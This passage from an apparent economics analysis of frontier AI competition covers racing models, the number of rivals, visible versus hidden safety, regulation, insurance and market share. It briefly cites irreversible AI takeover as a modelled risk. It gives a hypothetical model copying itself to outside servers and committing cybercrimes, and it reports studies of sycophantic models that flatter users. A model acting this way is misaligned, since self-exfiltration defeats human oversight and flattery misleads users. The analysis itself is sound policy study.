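Gan takes the starting numbers from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which uses three companies, 18 months at full speed, and a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. It offers these numbers "for the sake of example", not as estimates. Because Gan fits the contest to an assumed racing speed, the results show what could explain such a race, but are not evidence that one will happen.

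Even then, the assumed speed fixes only the product of m and the fraction of the total value that comes from the prize. Reducing the prize from half of the total value to a quarter therefore has the same effect as halving m, and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 49 percent. The size of the prize and the steepness of the rule that awards it matter equally, as they do near a tie in the illustration.

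The contest accounts for less of the gap if AI development is less dangerous. When the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent. Removing the contest first closes 69 percent of this smaller gap, and removing it second closes 20 percent. The average is 44 percent, so a larger share of the gap comes from labs ignoring the danger they create for each other.

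If the risk from a full-speed race is below about 12 percent, impatience and the shared hazard alone would make labs go faster than Gan assumes, and the contest is not needed to explain the race. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, although these are not estimates for a full-speed race. If the risk is that low, the finding that the contest causes most of the danger deserves little weight.

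The number of labs matters too. Two labs spend 11 percent of their computing power on research, with a 53 percent probability of catastrophe. Four or five labs spend 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the probability rises to 81 percent. Three labs reach the same levels when m doubles. These cases assume that total danger at a given pace stays the same however many labs there are. If each new lab adds its own danger, labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

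Gan's hybrid payoff also leaves out revenue from customers before the race ends, and a lab's fixed value does not depend on its speed. Counting that revenue could slow labs down, because they would have a reason to keep computing power for customers instead of research. It could also speed them up, because they would lose sales if their models fell behind.

### Slowing one lab or all of them

If one lab cuts its research to the common-rule level of 0.06 percent, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, but this drop is only 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

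When one lab slows down, whether its rivals do too depends on how large the prize is compared with what they keep regardless of who wins. The slowdown raises each rival's chance of winning. If the prize is most of what a rival could earn, its expected earnings rise enough that going faster offers a smaller proportional gain, so it slows down. If the prize is a small part, the main effect is that each month of speed adds more to its chance of winning than before, so it speeds up. With three labs, the dividing line is a prize worth three times one lab's fixed value, which is also Gan's baseline. At that prize, rivals barely respond to a small slowdown by one lab, but they slow down in response to a large one.

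Publishing every capability finding immediately would remove both causes of the race. No lab could get ahead, because each one's discoveries would advance them all, and each would face all the danger that its research created. In the model, labs that published everything would choose the same pace as they would under a common rule. In practice, publication would be less effective, because labs could delay releases or keep some research private, and foreign competitors could use whatever they published.

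The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does neither of these things. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement that also covers board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump also backed rapid construction of data centres and planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

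Gan argues that turning the accord's controls and audits into law would not slow the race, because each lab would still choose its own speed and face the same 8.3-point hurdle. If a rule raised every lab's safety share to 25 percent, adding a common research limit would lower the probability of catastrophe from 54 to 4 percent.

The AI Futures Project proposes limits that would indirectly restrict speed. One option would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for improving capability. Labs could not meet the safety requirement by taking computing power from customers, as they do in Gan's model. Gan calculates that holding all three labs to 5 percent research would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, even if they spent nothing extra on safety.

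Regulators would still have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which AI Futures Project expects to be very difficult. It therefore suggests making companies publish the code and results of their required safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that used this computing power to improve its models would then have to share the improvement with its competitors.

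## Whether more rivals make development more dangerous

Governments can influence how many companies develop advanced AI, for example by blocking or allowing mergers. The economist Mattias Polborn has worked on two models with opposite results on whether fewer rivals would be safer. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), two rivals are more dangerous than three or more. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, the danger grows as more companies compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks.

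### When the least careful developer sets the risk

In Polborn's 2025 model, n developers each decide how much freedom to give their AI systems. More freedom makes a system more useful, but beyond some unknown level the system causes a catastrophe for everyone. Restrictions cost nothing to impose, so a careful developer gives up only competitive strength.

The dangerous level is the same for every developer, so only the loosest restrictions affect the risk. If the least restricted system turns out to be safe, all the others are safe too. The Tullock formula divides a prize according to how much freedom each developer allows. A developer's expected payoff is

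(1 − risk) × share × V − risk

where V is the value of the whole prize on a scale on which a catastrophe costs each developer 1.

A developer that is more careful than one of its rivals can gain market share without adding danger by loosening its restrictions to match that rival's. So in any pure-strategy equilibrium, all the developers are equally careful. The developer that values the prize most determines how careful they are, because it has the strongest reason to loosen its restrictions further and the others will follow.

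It is always an equilibrium for every developer to show no restraint, since one developer's caution cannot reduce the danger while its rivals show none. There may also be safer equilibria. Polborn focuses on the safest, which Hirshleifer had argued is the natural one for players to settle on in such games.

### Why two rivals can be the worst case

Suppose every developer has a share of 1/n, and one loosens its restrictions by 1 percent. Its share rises by m(n − 1)/n² percentage points. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls by ε percent, and a catastrophe would cost the developer its expected winnings, V/n, as well as the 1 that it costs everyone. The developer has no reason to make this change if

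m·V·(n − 1)/n² ≤ ε·(1 + V/n)

The fraction (n − 1)/n² falls from 0.25 for two developers to 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. A developer with more rivals gains less market share from a small improvement, so it has less reason to take risks. The same fraction appears in the formula for each developer's spending in the ordinary Tullock contest, where total spending still rises with the number of rivals. That total does not matter here because only the least careful developer affects the risk.

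Extra rivals also reduce what a developer would lose in a catastrophe, because its expected winnings are smaller. This hardly matters when V, the value of the prize, is small. If V is no more than 1, nobody would prefer an even chance of victory or catastrophe to surviving without the prize. Polborn proved that two is the worst number of rivals in that case.

In Polborn's numerical example, V is 0.1 and the risk rises in proportion to the freedom that developers allow, so ε equals risk/(1 − risk). The table shows the risk of catastrophe at the safest equilibrium. The condition above covers only small changes, but a developer may also gain from a large one, so the table gives the risk with and without large changes taken into account.

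| Developers | m = 3, small changes only | m = 3, any change | m = 30, small changes only | m = 30, any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 42% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 39% | 40% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32% | 38% |

Two developers are the worst case in every column, but at m = 30 the benefit of having five instead of two shrinks from 10 percentage points to about 4 when developers can make large changes. Decisiveness matters much more than the number of rivals. At m = 30, two developers accept a 42 percent risk of catastrophe for a prize worth a tenth of what they would lose in one. Each has an expected payoff of −0.39, but each could expect nearly 0.05 if they agreed to take almost no risk.

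These comparisons assume that new rivals are no keener to win than the existing ones. If two developers value the prize at 0.1 and a third values it at 0.2, the risk at m = 3 rises from 6.7 to 11.1 percent, because the first two match the newcomer's lower standards. Each company that enters a market makes it more likely that one of them will be unusually reckless. But Polborn notes that if competing more aggressively also costs money, developers that care much less about winning may not keep up with the keenest one.

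### When companies divide a fixed pool of resources

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, companies divide their resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety spending lowers the risk of "doom", an existential catastrophe, but delays AGI. The industry has a fixed pool of resources. When more companies share that pool, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

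If enough companies compete to build AGI, it becomes so dangerous that achieving it has a negative expected value. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call that number of companies the critical market size. Companies keep racing even beyond it, because dropping out would not protect them.

Suppose the company that builds AGI gains 100 if doom is avoided, every company loses 100 if it isn't, and the chance of doom is 60 percent whoever builds it. The winner's expected payoff is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100, or −20, while every other company's is −60. Every company would be better off if nobody built AGI, but if someone is going to build it, each would rather be the one that does.

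Making doom worse would not change that preference. If doom reduced each company's payoff by 1,000, winning would still be worth 40 more than losing, because a company would suffer the same disaster either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the "cancellation effect". It uses "suicide region" for conditions in which competition forces companies to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect a net loss from doing so.

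The cancellation is exact only if the risk is the same whoever wins. A company would have even more reason to race if it thought its own AGI would carry a 50 percent risk of doom and a rival's would carry 60 percent. In the example where doom is valued at −100, winning would be worth 0 instead of −20.

In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda suggest that this logic could explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while investing billions of dollars in it, and why they ask for rules that would also bind their rivals.

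The critical market size also affects whether limits on computing power would help. In the model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few companies, it can also make AGI safer, because they can do more safety work alongside their capability research. Above the critical size, extra resources increase the risk of doom. A limit on computing power might therefore make AGI less safe in a market with few companies. Dziuda suggests that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

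### Whose precautions count

The earlier illustration of safety budgets helps explain why the models give different results. With b = m = 1, developer i's revenue if there is no disaster is V(1 − sᵢ)/n. A rival's better AI model takes some of the developer's market share, but it also enlarges the market enough to offset the loss. The number of rivals therefore affects a developer's safety share only through how developers' precautions combine.

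The illustration originally assumed that the chance of avoiding disaster equals the developers' average safety share. It could instead equal the lowest share, as in Polborn's model, or the product of all the shares if each developer has an independent chance of causing a disaster. The table shows each developer's safety share at the safest equilibrium, with the chance of disaster in brackets.

| Chance of avoiding disaster | Two developers | Three developers | Five developers |
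|---|---|---|---|
| Average safety share | 33.3% (67%) | 25% (75%) | 16.7% (83%) |
| Lowest safety share | 50% (50%) | 50% (50%) | 50% (50%) |
| Product of all safety shares | 50% (75%) | 50% (88%) | 50% (97%) |

When risk depends on the average share of resources that developers spend on safety, a developer that moves 1 percent of its resources to safety reduces the risk by 0.5 percentage points if it has one rival, but by only 0.2 points if it has four. Developers therefore take fewer precautions as the number of rivals grows. Gan's baseline makes a similar assumption, and the risk there also rises with the number of labs.

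When the lowest share counts, a developer that cuts its safety share below everyone else's by 1 percentage point adds a full point of risk, however many rivals it has. Its incentive to be careful does not weaken as others enter. (Any common share below 50 percent is also an equilibrium, for the same reason that total recklessness is one in Polborn's model.)

If the risks are independent, each developer is as careful with five rivals as with two, but there are more chances for something to go wrong.

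Whether more rivals make development more dangerous probably depends on the type of danger. If all developers train their models by the same method, and that method produces uncontrollable systems beyond some level of capability, the least careful developer may largely determine the risk. The risk of theft is closer to independent across companies, because each company that stores a dangerous model gives thieves another target. Adding developers could therefore increase the risk of theft without changing the risk of uncontrollable systems.

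### What each developer could lose

Polborn's result also depends on a catastrophe costing far more than lost revenue. Suppose instead that a disaster destroys the market but does no other harm to the developers. The condition for the safest equilibrium becomes

m(n − 1)/n ≤ ε

The left-hand side now rises with n. At m = 3, the risk would be 60 percent with two developers, 67 percent with three and 71 percent with five, even though the least careful developer still determines it. A developer with a fifth of the market has less revenue to protect than one with half, and more of the market left to win.

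Between these extremes, the most dangerous number of developers can be greater than two. If V is 5, meaning the prize is worth five times the harm from a catastrophe, not counting lost winnings, development is equally dangerous with three or four developers and less dangerous with two or five.

A small V is appropriate for executives who think an accident could kill them and their families. If they worry only about a scandal that would bankrupt their company, the company's revenue is a better measure of what they could lose, and extra rivals make them less careful. Two companies could therefore respond differently to the same competition if their executives worry about different disasters.

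### Who pays for an extra competitor

A new company may bring new money and chips into the industry or take them from existing companies. Gan assumes that each lab keeps its own computing power as others enter, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume a fixed pool for the whole industry in their result about fragmentation.

An industry might have $60 billion to spend however many developers it contains, or each developer might bring its own $30 billion. In the illustration where average safety counts, developers spend the same shares of their budgets on safety under either assumption, but the totals differ.

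| Developers | Safety and capability spending with $60 billion in total | Safety and capability spending with $30 billion each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $20 billion and $40 billion | $20 billion and $40 billion |
| 3 | $15 billion and $45 billion | $22.5 billion and $67.5 billion |
| 5 | $10 billion and $50 billion | $25 billion and $125 billion |

If developers share a fixed pool of money, going from two developers to five halves total safety spending. If each developer brings its own money, safety spending rises by a quarter, but capability spending more than triples. Extra developers might still be useful in the second case if they published their safety research and the others could apply it. But if safety work has to keep pace with capability, adding developers is harmful in both cases, because capability spending rises from $2 to $5 for every $1 spent on safety.

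A fixed pool is more realistic over a few months, when chip factories can't produce much more than planned. Over several years, a promising new company can attract investors who would not have backed its rivals, and chipmakers can expand.

### The case for fewer developers

The argument for consolidation is strongest if developers draw on the same limited resources and each developer's precautions only slightly reduce a shared danger. In the illustration, merging five equal developers into two would then double the share of resources spent on safety, from a sixth to a third, and a single developer would spend half.

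Less competition could also leave companies with more profit to spend on precautions. The first *International AI Safety Report* cites theory and studies of other industries suggesting that companies in highly competitive markets tend to underinvest in safety when fixed costs are high, serving an extra customer is cheap and network effects are strong. AI meets the first two conditions, but the report found no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market.

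More profit does not guarantee more safety, however. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models several companies that use one provider's AI in competing products. Competition lowers the companies' profits and so their ability to invest, but it also gives them a reason to invest more in safety than they would if they coordinated to maximise their joint profit. Adding companies can therefore raise or lower total safety investment.

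Some economists and antitrust scholars think AI may be a natural monopoly, an industry that tends to end up with one supplier. They point to the high cost of training a model compared with running it, and to the data that companies with many users can collect. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) disputes this. If it is right, governments can't count on the market to consolidate by itself and would have to decide whether to encourage consolidation.

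### The case against consolidation

If a catastrophe would cause developers losses far greater than their revenue, and the risk depends on the least careful developer, merging five developers into two makes development more dangerous. Only a merger into one would remove the competitive pressure. In Polborn's model, a monopolist is perfectly safe, but only because capability has no value without a rival to beat. A real monopolist could sell more by improving its product, and would still have little reason to prevent harm to people who aren't its customers.

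A merger can also turn two distant rivals into one close one. Suppose m = 20 in a $10 billion market, and A's model has a capability of 120 while B's and C's each have 80. A has almost the whole market, and improving its model by 1 percent would bring in only about $1 million a year. If B and C merge and build a model with a capability of 115, the same improvement is worth about $400 million a year to A. A then has one fewer rival but a much stronger reason to skip a safety test.

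Concentration creates other dangers. If hospitals, banks and governments all depend on one or two developers' models, a single fault can affect them all at once, which the *International AI Safety Report* calls a single point of failure. A dominant developer could also raise prices or gain undue political influence.

Competition may favour safer products if customers can recognise them. According to an article from the Civitas Institute, this works only if consumers understand how likely and severe AI risks are. The article cites California's SB 53, a law that requires AI developers to disclose some safety information. If the industry consolidated, customers who disliked a company's safety record would have fewer alternatives.

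### Changing incentives without merging

Companies can agree on safety measures while still competing for customers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that laboratories worry about breaking antitrust law when they cooperate, and that governments should create specific ways for them to do so. It also notes that the European Union's AI Act already raises safety standards for several developers at once, by requiring developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate those models and reduce their risks.

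Gan notes that US officials assess qualifying research ventures and standard-setting under a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Gan distinguishes agreements about safety or the pace of research from agreements about prices and output. Even so, the companies that signed the White House accord could face antitrust questions over their plan to meet regularly and set safety standards.

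Governments could also add a cautious competitor. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project that puts safety ahead of speed can improve the outcome, partly by encouraging private companies to be more careful. This would work less well if the overall risk depended on the least careful developer, because even a perfectly safe public project could leave everyone exposed to the most reckless private company.

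## Safety that customers reward and safety they cannot see

Some precautions win customers, although the illustration of safety budgets treats every precaution as a commercial sacrifice. A bank will pay more for an AI model that rarely invents facts and keeps the bank's data private. It has less reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, because most of the victims would be strangers and the bank can't easily tell whether the tests were any good.

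Visible safety is what customers notice and pay for. Hidden safety reduces harms that they do not observe or do not bear. Many precautions fall somewhere between the two:

| Precaution | Who it protects | What customers notice |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing invented facts | Customers | Most of the improvement |
| Protecting data | Customers and people in their records | Promises, and leaks that become public |
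| Keeping a coding agent within its permissions | Customers and owners of other computer systems | Damage to their own systems |
| Refusing to help with cyberattacks | Potential victims | Mainly refusals of innocent requests |
| Testing for dangerous abilities before release | Everyone | A later release |

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, similarly distinguishes accidents that harm a company's customers from accidents that harm third parties. An AI coding agent that shuts down a customer's systems would be an accident of the first kind, and a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits cybercrimes would be one of the second. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that markets do more to prevent the first kind, because customers pay less for products they expect to harm them. Developers may still give little attention to a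 rare fault in a coding agent, because customers can't judge how likely it is even though they would be the victims.

### Competing on visible safety

The illustration can include both kinds of safety. Developer i now spends a share vᵢ of its resources on visible safety, hᵢ on hidden safety and the rest, cᵢ = 1 − vᵢ − hᵢ, on capability. Customers respond to visible safety as well as capability, so its market share is

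vᵢᵗ·cᵢᵐ / (v₁ᵗ·c₁ᵐ + … + vₙᵗ·cₙᵐ)

The exponent t measures how strongly customers respond to visible safety. Only hidden safety prevents a disaster, and the chance of avoiding one equals the developers' average h. As before, total revenue rises with average capability to the power b.

When all developers have the same budget, moving a little more money into each use raises a developer's expected revenue by these proportions per unit, before subtracting what the money would have earned elsewhere:

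- **Hidden safety:** 1/(nh), because a disaster is less likely.
- **Visible safety:** t(n − 1)/(nv), because the developer takes customers from its rivals.
- **Capability:** [b + m(n − 1)]/(nc), because the market grows and the developer gets more of it.

In equilibrium the three are equal, since otherwise a developer would move money to the most rewarding use. Hidden safety, visible safety and capability therefore receive resources in the proportions 1 : t(n − 1) : b + m(n − 1). They add up to 1, so

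**h = 1/(1 + b + (m + t)(n − 1))** and **v = t(n − 1)h**

With two developers and b = m = 1, hidden safety is 1/(3 + t) and total safety is (1 + t)/(3 + t).

| What customers respond to | Capability | Visible safety | Hidden safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability only (m = 1, t = 0) | 66.7% | 0% | 33.3% | 67% |
| Capability and visible safety (m = 1, t = 1) | 50% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
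| Visible safety only (m = 0, t = 1) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 67% |

When customers start to care about visible safety, total safety spending rises from a third of developers' resources to a half, but disaster becomes more likely. Developers now compete for customers on visible safety as well as capability, and they make room for it by cutting spending on both capability and hidden safety by a quarter. Total safety spending would therefore give the false impression that the industry had become more careful.

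The last row shows that customers' concern for visible safety does not reduce hidden safety if it replaces concern for capability. Hidden safety falls only when the two concerns together make the contest more decisive.

Safety work that customers cannot see may also improve behaviour they reward. VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's safety obsession became enterprise AI's killer feature* describes how Anthropic monitors features inside its models that correspond to concepts such as deception and bias. The same monitoring catches inconsistent behaviour, which business customers dislike.

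In the illustration with t = 1, if visible safety work prevents up to half as much danger as the same amount of hidden work, developers cut hidden work by just enough to keep the chance of disaster at 75 percent. If visible work is more effective than that, they do no purely hidden work. Visible work must be more than two thirds as effective as hidden work for disaster to be less likely than it was when customers ignored safety.

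### Companies that build on someone else's model

Many of an AI developer's customers are companies that put its model into their own products. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies whose chatbots might offer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The model provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates a fee with the provider, adds safety training with its own data and decides how much to sell. Accidents cost the agencies money through fines or lost reputation. The provider doesn't pay for accidents directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

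The agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits because each ignores what its gains cost its rivals. Suppose two agencies have products that are halfway between unrelated and identical. In Tsoy's equations, each dollar of profit that one agency gains from a safer chatbot costs the other 25 cents. If doubling the amount of safety data halves the avoidable cost of accidents, each agency uses about 15 percent more safety data than they would if they decided jointly. With five agencies, each dollar gained costs the rivals a total of 57 cents, and the excess is 53 percent.

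This safety is excessive only from the industry's point of view. Even Tsoy's main measure of welfare, which includes consumers' gains from the products, omits the harm consumers suffer from accidents.

The provider, by contrast, may invest too little in safety training, because the training helps every agency but the provider recovers only part of the benefit through fees. With equal bargaining power and a flat subscription, it recovers half. The agencies might all gain by paying for more training, but they negotiate separately and never agree to do so. As long as they add their own training, they make up for the provider's shortfall, though at a higher cost.

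Tsoy's model covers routine errors and excludes catastrophic risks. It also assumes that extra safety training never makes an AI model less useful. In an extension with several providers, competition lowers fees but leaves safety investment unchanged. The results are therefore encouraging about safety that customers can see, but they offer little evidence about developers that must choose between capability and protecting outsiders.

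### When a weak rule makes products less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a similar supply chain and finds that a minimum safety standard can reduce safety. In the simplest version of the model, a provider builds a general-purpose model and a specialist adapts it. Revenue is proportional to the final product's safety, and the two companies agree in advance how to divide that revenue. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

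If the provider and the specialist split the revenue equally and no rule applies, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.1875. If a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, the provider can stop investing in safety, because the specialist will do all the work itself rather than give up the product. The provider's profit rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls to 0.005, and safety falls to 0.49.

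In this example, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires, and one just above 0.375 reduces safety by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak standard for the specialist will backfire however the two companies divide the revenue, as long as both get some of it.

Regulating both companies can avoid the problem. If the provider must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Without the rule, the specialist would gain by adding less safety once the provider had reached 0.5.

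In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard never reduces safety. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simplified costs and to their not explicitly modeling competition and bargaining between the companies. The result depends heavily on how downstream companies respond to the provider. Without a rule, Laufer and colleagues' specialist adds the same 0.25 whatever the provider has done. A provider that cuts safety therefore ends up with a less safe product and less revenue, unless a rule forces the specialist to fill the gap. Tsoy's downstream companies fill the gap even without a rule, so a weak rule gives the provider no new way to shift work onto them. A very strict rule could still drive the provider out of the market or lead companies not to use AI.

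Tsoy's assumption seems reasonable for faults that a customer can fix. A travel agency can train its chatbot not to give legal advice, but it can do little to stop the underlying model from helping criminals elsewhere.

### What business customers say and do

Businesses say safety affects which model they buy. In a 2024 survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures (quoted in Willison, 2024), 46 percent of organisations that changed models cited security and safety as a reason, 44 percent cited price, and 42 percent cited performance.

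These answers are weak evidence of demand for safety that customers cannot see. "Security and safety" includes protecting the customer's own data, and Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which markets itself as a safety-focused company. The survey also found that some businesses moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet when Sonnet became the most capable model available. Safety may have mattered to them, but capability seems to have determined when they switched.

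Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed technology chiefs at 100 of the world's 2,000 largest companies for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Still Leads in Enterprise AI Arms Race*, 65 percent preferred to buy from established suppliers where possible, citing trust, easier integration and simpler purchasing. That trust can come from familiarity as well as from a good safety record.

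Some customers do look more closely. Gunjan Patel, an engineering director at the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, told VentureBeat that Anthropic had prioritised safety and security much more than other developers. A security company is probably better able than most customers to judge this, and has more reason to care.

### A precaution that users dislike

Users can notice a precaution and still prefer a model without it. Many AI models are sycophantic, meaning they flatter users and agree with them too readily. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model several sets of instructions and tested whether it stuck to correct answers when a user repeatedly challenged them. It was accurate 82 percent of the time when told to put accuracy above agreement, 60 percent with no special instructions and 9 percent when told to be very sycophantic.

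About 400 people then used these versions to discuss policy questions or improve emails. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Their finished emails were of similar quality whichever version they used, so a developer that made its model keep its answers when users disagreed could lose approval with no visible benefit to offset the loss.

More flattery than usual doesn't seem to help either. Naveed and Fain found that the extra-sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 1,500 participants, in which people found a more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again. Using a newer model, GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o, made them 5.6 points more likely to choose the chatbot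 again.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9 percent higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones and said they were 13 percent more likely to use the model again. This appears to contradict Conlon and Schwardmann's finding, but they compared a sycophantic chatbot with an even more sycophantic one. The results may differ because users like some flattery but don't want ever more of it.

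Developers often train models on people's choices between pairs of answers, which could build this preference into the models. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the answers people chose were somewhat more validating on average than the ones they rejected, but ties were common, and the preference for validation was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

Competition therefore seems more likely to preserve the current level of flattery than to increase it. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models from 17 companies, and every one gave more arguments for the user's initial view than against it. They found no significant trend since 2024. The harm may also be smaller than many researchers expect. Talking to the ordinary sycophantic chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite initial views closer together.

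### A public dispute over safeguards

Customers sometimes react to risks that fall mainly on other people. In February 2026, the Pentagon dropped Anthropic after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on military use, and OpenAI agreed to a contract worth up to $200 million. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires* reports that the dispute concerned mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

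Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026) reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent on 28 February from the day before, compared with a typical daily change of 9 percent. Downloads fell by 13 percent. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store that day. Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge amidst deal with US Department of War* (2026) shows that Claude had ranked 124th a month earlier, but had made most of that climb by 22 February.

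These figures show that a safety dispute can quickly change which apps consumers choose, but not how much revenue shifted as a result. ChatGPT fell only to second place in the app store, and a large percentage rise in uninstalls can involve a small fraction of users. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear.

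Switching is easy for many consumers because they already use several assistants. In the survey behind *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), 86 percent of respondents had used ChatGPT in the past month and 77 percent had used Gemini, so at least 63 percent had used both. This makes it easy for consumers to join a boycott of one assistant, but also to abandon it.

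The dispute was also unusually easy for customers to follow because Anthropic and OpenAI made opposite choices in public. Customers rarely learn that a developer has shortened a safety test. Anthropic's position on the safeguard attracted some buyers but drove away a major customer.

### How much capability safeguards cost

The safety tax is AI researchers' term for the capability a model loses through safety training. *Safety Tax* (2025) measured it by training a reasoning model, which works through problems step by step, to handle harmful requests safely. One set of training data reduced the model's average accuracy on reasoning tests by 7 percent. Another, which taught it just to refuse, made it safer but reduced accuracy by 31 percent.

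The commercial cost of such losses depends on the market's decisiveness, m. If two equal developers share a $10 billion market and one loses 7 percent of its capability, its revenue falls by $0.18 billion a year at m = 1 and $0.91 billion at m = 5. If it loses 31 percent, its revenue falls by $0.91 billion at m = 1 and $3.6 billion at m = 5. A better training method that cuts the capability loss from 31 to 7 percent can therefore protect a developer's revenue about as well as a drop in decisiveness from m = 5 to m = 1.

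Researchers have proposed several methods for reducing the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes work on better safety examples and protecting the parts of a model that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes selecting moderately difficult training examples and rewarding behaviour that a program can check. The large differences between methods suggest that much of the tax is avoidable.

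The 2025 measurements come from fairly small models, so they are a poor guide to what the leading developers lose today. They cover only one kind of cost. A developer may also need computing power to monitor its models, lose customers when its models refuse innocent requests, or delay a release for months of testing. Better training methods would do little to reduce the cost of delay.

### Ratings, audits and insurance

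A trustworthy rating could let customers see hidden safety. In the illustration, suppose customers respond to hidden safety as strongly as they responded to visible safety when t = 1. Two developers would then spend half their resources on hidden safety, the same share they would choose if they decided together, and the chance of disaster would fall to 50 percent. If customers cannot see hidden safety, the same level of concern raises that chance to 75 percent.

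A real rating would probably measure both hidden safety (h) and features that merely look safe (v). Suppose it gives them weights of q and 1 − q, so that market share rises with h to the power q and v to the power 1 − q. Hidden safety then receives (1 + q)/4 of each developer's resources. For the rating to make disaster less likely than if customers ignored safety, q must be above one third. A rating based mostly on published policies and polished demonstrations could therefore be worse than having no rating.

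People pay for credible information about risks to themselves. In an experiment in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label guaranteeing that an AI service would not leak their data, and their average bid was close to the theoretical optimum. But the guarantee was perfect and the cost of a leak was easy to calculate, whereas no auditor could guarantee that a model will never contribute to a catastrophe.

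Even a perfect rating may not persuade customers to pay for other people's safety. One customer's purchase barely changes the risk of a global disaster, and everyone else shares any benefit. The audits in the White House accord would affect market share only if customers learned the results and cared enough to act on them. A regulator could instead require a good result before release, although the audits would have to be hard to game. Tsoy assumes that regulators can enforce standards perfectly.

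Insurers have a more direct reason to care about harm to third parties, because they pay for it when their policyholders are liable. Trout points to American car insurers, which jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. The institute also rates headlights, including whether they dazzle oncoming drivers, a danger that a car buyer might ignore. An AI insurer could similarly inspect a developer's precautions and charge more if they are weak.

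Developers may not buy such insurance voluntarily. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to insure against a disaster that would cost far more. Trout therefore recommends requiring leading developers to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through a specialist insurer that they own together. A developer that neglected safety measures that its customers can't see would then pay higher premiums every year.

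## Market share that carries over to the next model

Some of a developer's advantage carries over from one generation of models to the next, so a developer that spends an extra month testing a model may lose customers who would also have bought its next one. The calculations so far left this out, because they treated a year's revenue as the whole reward for winning that year's contest.

### What a developer keeps

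*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes several ways an early lead can last. Users' prompts and corrections provide data for improving a model, especially on unusual requests that its developer did not anticipate. AI assistants learn their users' habits and become part of how a business works, which makes switching difficult. Each generation of leading models costs more to train than the last, so a developer with more revenue can better afford the next one. A developer can also use its best model to help build the successor.

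This last advantage does not depend on market share. A developer that delays a public launch loses customers and their data, but it can still use the model internally to help with research. If a precaution restricted internal use, the developer would lose that help too.

The data advantage may also be modest. Choi and colleagues cite the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, who argue that the advantage is weaker when rivals can get similar data, or when more data soon stops improving the product.

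### Two generations of models

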